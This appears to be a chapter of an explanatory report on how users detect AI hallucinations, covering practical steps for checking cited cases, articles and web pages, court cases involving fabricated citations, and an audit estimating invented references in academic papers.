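An answer that looks odd is the cue people seem to use most readily. Slightly more than half of the comments in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* described spotting fabrications by judgement alone. The most common sign, named in slightly under half of those, was an answer that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Some students were suspicious of answers that were too long or too general, or that agreed with everything they said. People can catch clumsy errors from these signs but not fluent ones, which may be why participants in *The Decision to Verify* were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

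Prior knowledge lets people recognise a mistake without looking anything up. Some users say they check more when they lack it, but others who lack it don't realise there is anything to check. One participant in the German-language survey gave "I thought ChatGPT was reputable" as the reason for not verifying, and another assumed that the information came from valid Google sources.

Trust has a similarly mixed effect. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often click on the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. This reverses the laboratory finding that people with more trust check less. People who distrust a summary may ignore it, while those who trust it may click to read more, or may have come to trust it because the pages they opened agreed with it. The Ipsos results fit this explanation. According to Reeves, about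 a third of users saw no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and about a third saw no need when they completely distrusted it.

People may check AI answers less as they get used to them. About a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode once a month said they finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. We would expect this difference if each unremarkable answer made the next one seem safer. But people who like to finish their search there may also be more likely to use it daily, so the figures don't prove that habit made anyone careless.

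Even discovering a fabrication doesn't reliably change this. About two-thirds of the users in the German-language survey had noticed one, yet 49% of all users said their trust was unchanged, and only 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some went back to ordinary searching. One became more suspicious but said, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less."

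## Fabricated references in courts, research papers and reports

Most unchecked fabrications leave no trace, but an invented reference in a court filing or a journal can end up on the public record. It is also the easiest kind of fabrication to catch, because anyone can look up whether the cited work exists. Finding the work doesn't show that it supports the claim, which the user can check only by reading it.

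### How to look up a case, an article or a web page

The citation for an American court case usually gives the parties' names, followed by the volume, series and page of the law reports. The user can paste it into Citation Lookup, a tool on the free website CourtListener, which opens the matching case. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool finds only the first citation in a longer passage, so each one needs its own search. The National Archives and the charity BAILII have free collections of British judgments. After finding a case, the user compares its parties, court and year with the ones the assistant gave.

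The best way to start checking a journal article is to search for its exact title in Google Scholar or an ordinary search engine. The user should then try to reach the article's page on the publisher's site and compare the title, authors, journal and year with those in the reference. Many articles also have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to that page.

For a web page, the user opens the link and compares the headline, publisher and date with those in the citation. If the link is dead, they can search for the title and the site's name, or try the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old pages. A dead link is weak evidence of fabrication because websites often move or delete pages.

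Each of these look-ups should take about a minute, or several if the first search finds nothing.

A real identifier can make an invented work look genuine, so users need to check that the title and the identifier lead to the same work. For example, an assistant might cite an article called "What Tenants Know about Deposit Deadlines" and give a DOI that opens a real article about rent control in a respected housing journal. A tenant who checked only that the link worked would be reassured. Similarly, almost every page in a volume of law reports belongs to some case, so an invented citation can lead to a real judgment between other people.

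| What the user finds | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| Title, authors, year and identifier all match | The work exists, but may not support the claim |
| Title and authors match, year or page is wrong | A real work with a careless citation |
| Identifier leads to a different work | An invented work or a mixed-up reference, so search for the title |
| Author is real, but nobody lists the title | Probably an invented work |
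| Nothing matches | Probably an invented work, unless it is obscure or behind a paywall |

The look of a reference is a poor substitute for this search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona cited an earlier ruling that described invented cases with plausible names and actual courts and dates. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten AI models, found that the invented ones listed fewer authors, 1.81 on average, but many real articles also have only one or two.

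Asking other assistants is more informative. When at least three models in that audit gave the same citation, it was accurate 95.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 16.5%. This fits the earlier argument that separate models are unlikely to invent the same reference. But asking three assistants takes longer than searching for the title and would still miss some errors.

Users also have to find and open the work itself. In August 2025, the Law Office of Steven A. Feldman & Associates (2025) told a New York judge that public sources had confirmed some of its cases only through other cases that cited them, and that these had proved unreliable. Feldman filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations three times. In February 2026 the judge ruled against his client by default as a punishment, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*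 (2026). Users have to open even the results they find in legal databases, because the databases now have ways of representing invented cases, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to a correction that was still wrong

In the best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers in a personal injury case against an airline filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Asking ChatGPT for the decisions was in effect a same-model check, and it produced more text but no evidence that the cases existed.

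Three years later, lawyers in Nevada failed to correct fake citations even after a clear warning. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, was representing a woman in a lawsuit against several brothels. After the judge dismissed claims in the case, her lawyers filed a motion asking him to reconsider. Guinasso, a local lawyer, had used AI for the motion, and nobody had checked the citations. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the judge's account of what followed.

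One of the defendants, Bistro, pointed out that some cited sources didn't exist, some quotations were not in the cases, and some real cases didn't support the argument. The woman's lawyers dismissed this as quibbling, but their reply also contained misquotations, which Bistro pointed out too. About a month later, an NCOSE lawyer drafted corrected versions of both documents.

The corrected motion still relied on *Cross*, a case that doesn't exist, and *Marcum*, a real case that doesn't address the point at issue. Searching for *Cross* would have exposed it in about a minute, but someone would have had to read *Marcum* to see the problem. The motion used both to support a central argument, that under Nevada law a contract signed under threat is void from the start. Masnick quotes the judge as saying that the woman's new local lawyer could find no Nevada law to support this. Anyone who had tried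 to replace *Cross* with a real case would therefore have found a problem with the argument as well as the citation.

The judge struck out the faulty filings, refused to reconsider his ruling, and ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees. Six NCOSE lawyers were on the case at the time, and both Guinasso and the lawyer who drafted the corrections said that NCOSE's team was supposed to double-check his citations. Adding reviewers doesn't help if each one assumes that someone else has checked the citations.

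In England, two senior officials at the Crown Prosecution Service failed to notice that a cited case was invented when deciding whether to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor's written decision to go ahead referred three times to a judgment called *R v J*, with a correctly formatted Court of Appeal number. Her superior confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the document in October and found that the case didn't exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) says the *Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search.

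The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference to the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) indicates in its title that the service had made such a mistake before. English courts often use initials to protect children's identities, so a name like *R v J* is almost useless for a search, and users have to check that the year and number match.

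### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI fabrications. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gave the total as 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to search. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

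New cases may be getting rarer. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline probably reflects a delay in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database contained only 690 in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, the last two weeks of December can't plausibly account for all the other 254, so Charlotin must have found many of them months later. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably grow in the same way.

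According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The typical person in the database is therefore closer to an ordinary user than to the professionals in the famous cases, with no legal training and perhaps unaware that a free look-up exists.

### An audit of 111 million references

Academic papers allow a broader count, because researchers can check references automatically without waiting for someone to complain. In May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, published an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, mostly from 2020 to 2025. They didn't try to identify individual fabrications, but estimated how many there were in five steps:

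1. They searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of the references.
2. They used an AI model to remove unmatched items that probably weren't academic works. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clear match or if several papers consistently cited a work with the same title.
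5. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and counted only the increase as AI fabrications.

The last step matters because some real references have no match, for instance when a title is garbled or the work is obscure. If 1% had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated fabrication rate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

| Collection | Papers it holds | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
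|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in these collections for the whole of 2025. Their data end in August, and they assumed that the trend continued until December. The estimate may be too low because their matching tolerated spelling differences, and an invented title that several papers had copied from one another could pass as real.

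AI is probably the cause, though the evidence is indirect. The increase was larger in fields where papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (*r* = 0.44), and among authors with fewer earlier publications, who would find it harder to recognise a fake. The rise in fabricated references in papers up to August 2025 is consistent with the apparent fall in court cases, because that fall began in 2026.

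Moderators and journals stopped few of these references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who screen papers but don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The highest-ranked tenth of journals had markedly fewer invented references and the lowest-ranked tenth markedly more, but the rest showed no steady trend with rank.

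The fabricated references were also spread thinly across papers. Most of the growth came from papers in which a tenth or fewer of the references had no match, so random spot checks often miss them. If two of a paper's 40 references are fabricated, someone who looks up five at random will miss both 76% of the time. A reader who can't look up all 40 should check the ones that support the claims they plan to use.

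Invented references can also appear in the tools people use to check them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cite but nobody can trace to a real publication. A user who searches for such a title will get a result, but as with Feldman's cases, it proves only that somebody else cited the work. The user needs to find the article itself, or at least the publisher's page for it.

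Journal reviewers and opposing lawyers don't check reports by companies and governments. Hale (2026) wrote that a major KPMG report on AI was full of AI fabrications. Zhao and colleagues mention fake citations in a high-profile American government report on children's health.

### What recorded failures leave out

We can't tell from any of these counts how well checking works, because a successful check leaves no record. Suppose AI puts 1,000 invented cases into lawyers' drafts, the lawyers delete 900, and courts later discover 50 of the rest. The database gains at most 50 entries, even though the lawyers caught 90% of the invented cases. It would gain the same number if AI had invented only 100 cases, the lawyers had caught none, and courts had discovered 50.

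Court records of fabrications also depend on someone else checking the citations. Bistro's lawyers had good reason to read the other side's citations closely, but a tenant who relies on an invented guide has no opponent to check it. Even in court, both sides can rely on AI-invented citations, as they did in a Mississippi dispute over legal fees described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026.

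The failures show that people with the skill and a duty to check don't always do it. Lawyers know how to find a case and risk fines if they cite a false one, yet hundreds have filed fabrications that a short search would have exposed. They may still be a small minority. Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

### When the source is real

Checking that a source exists won't show that the assistant has misdescribed it, as it did with *Marcum*. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented titles, and harder to detect. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court reprimanded a former government lawyer whose AI-drafted brief contained invented quotations and misstated what courts had decided. Looking up the names of real cases would not have revealed either fault.

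Someone who learns of such an error can also correct only part of it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases, which were real. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

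In April 2026, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper and read in the summary that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes workshops in which people in Manchester and Bristol wrote poems about environmental change. It didn't examine memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that he recognised the error only because he had written the paper.

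A look-up would have found the paper, with the right authors and a genuine DOI. Only the year would have been wrong, 2019 instead of 2018, and most people would reasonably have put that down to carelessness. Illingworth says that AI tools have almost stopped giving him invented references, and that he now mostly sees summaries that claim more than the source does. He estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. A reader who had never heard of his paper could have opened it and searched for "27" or "memory".
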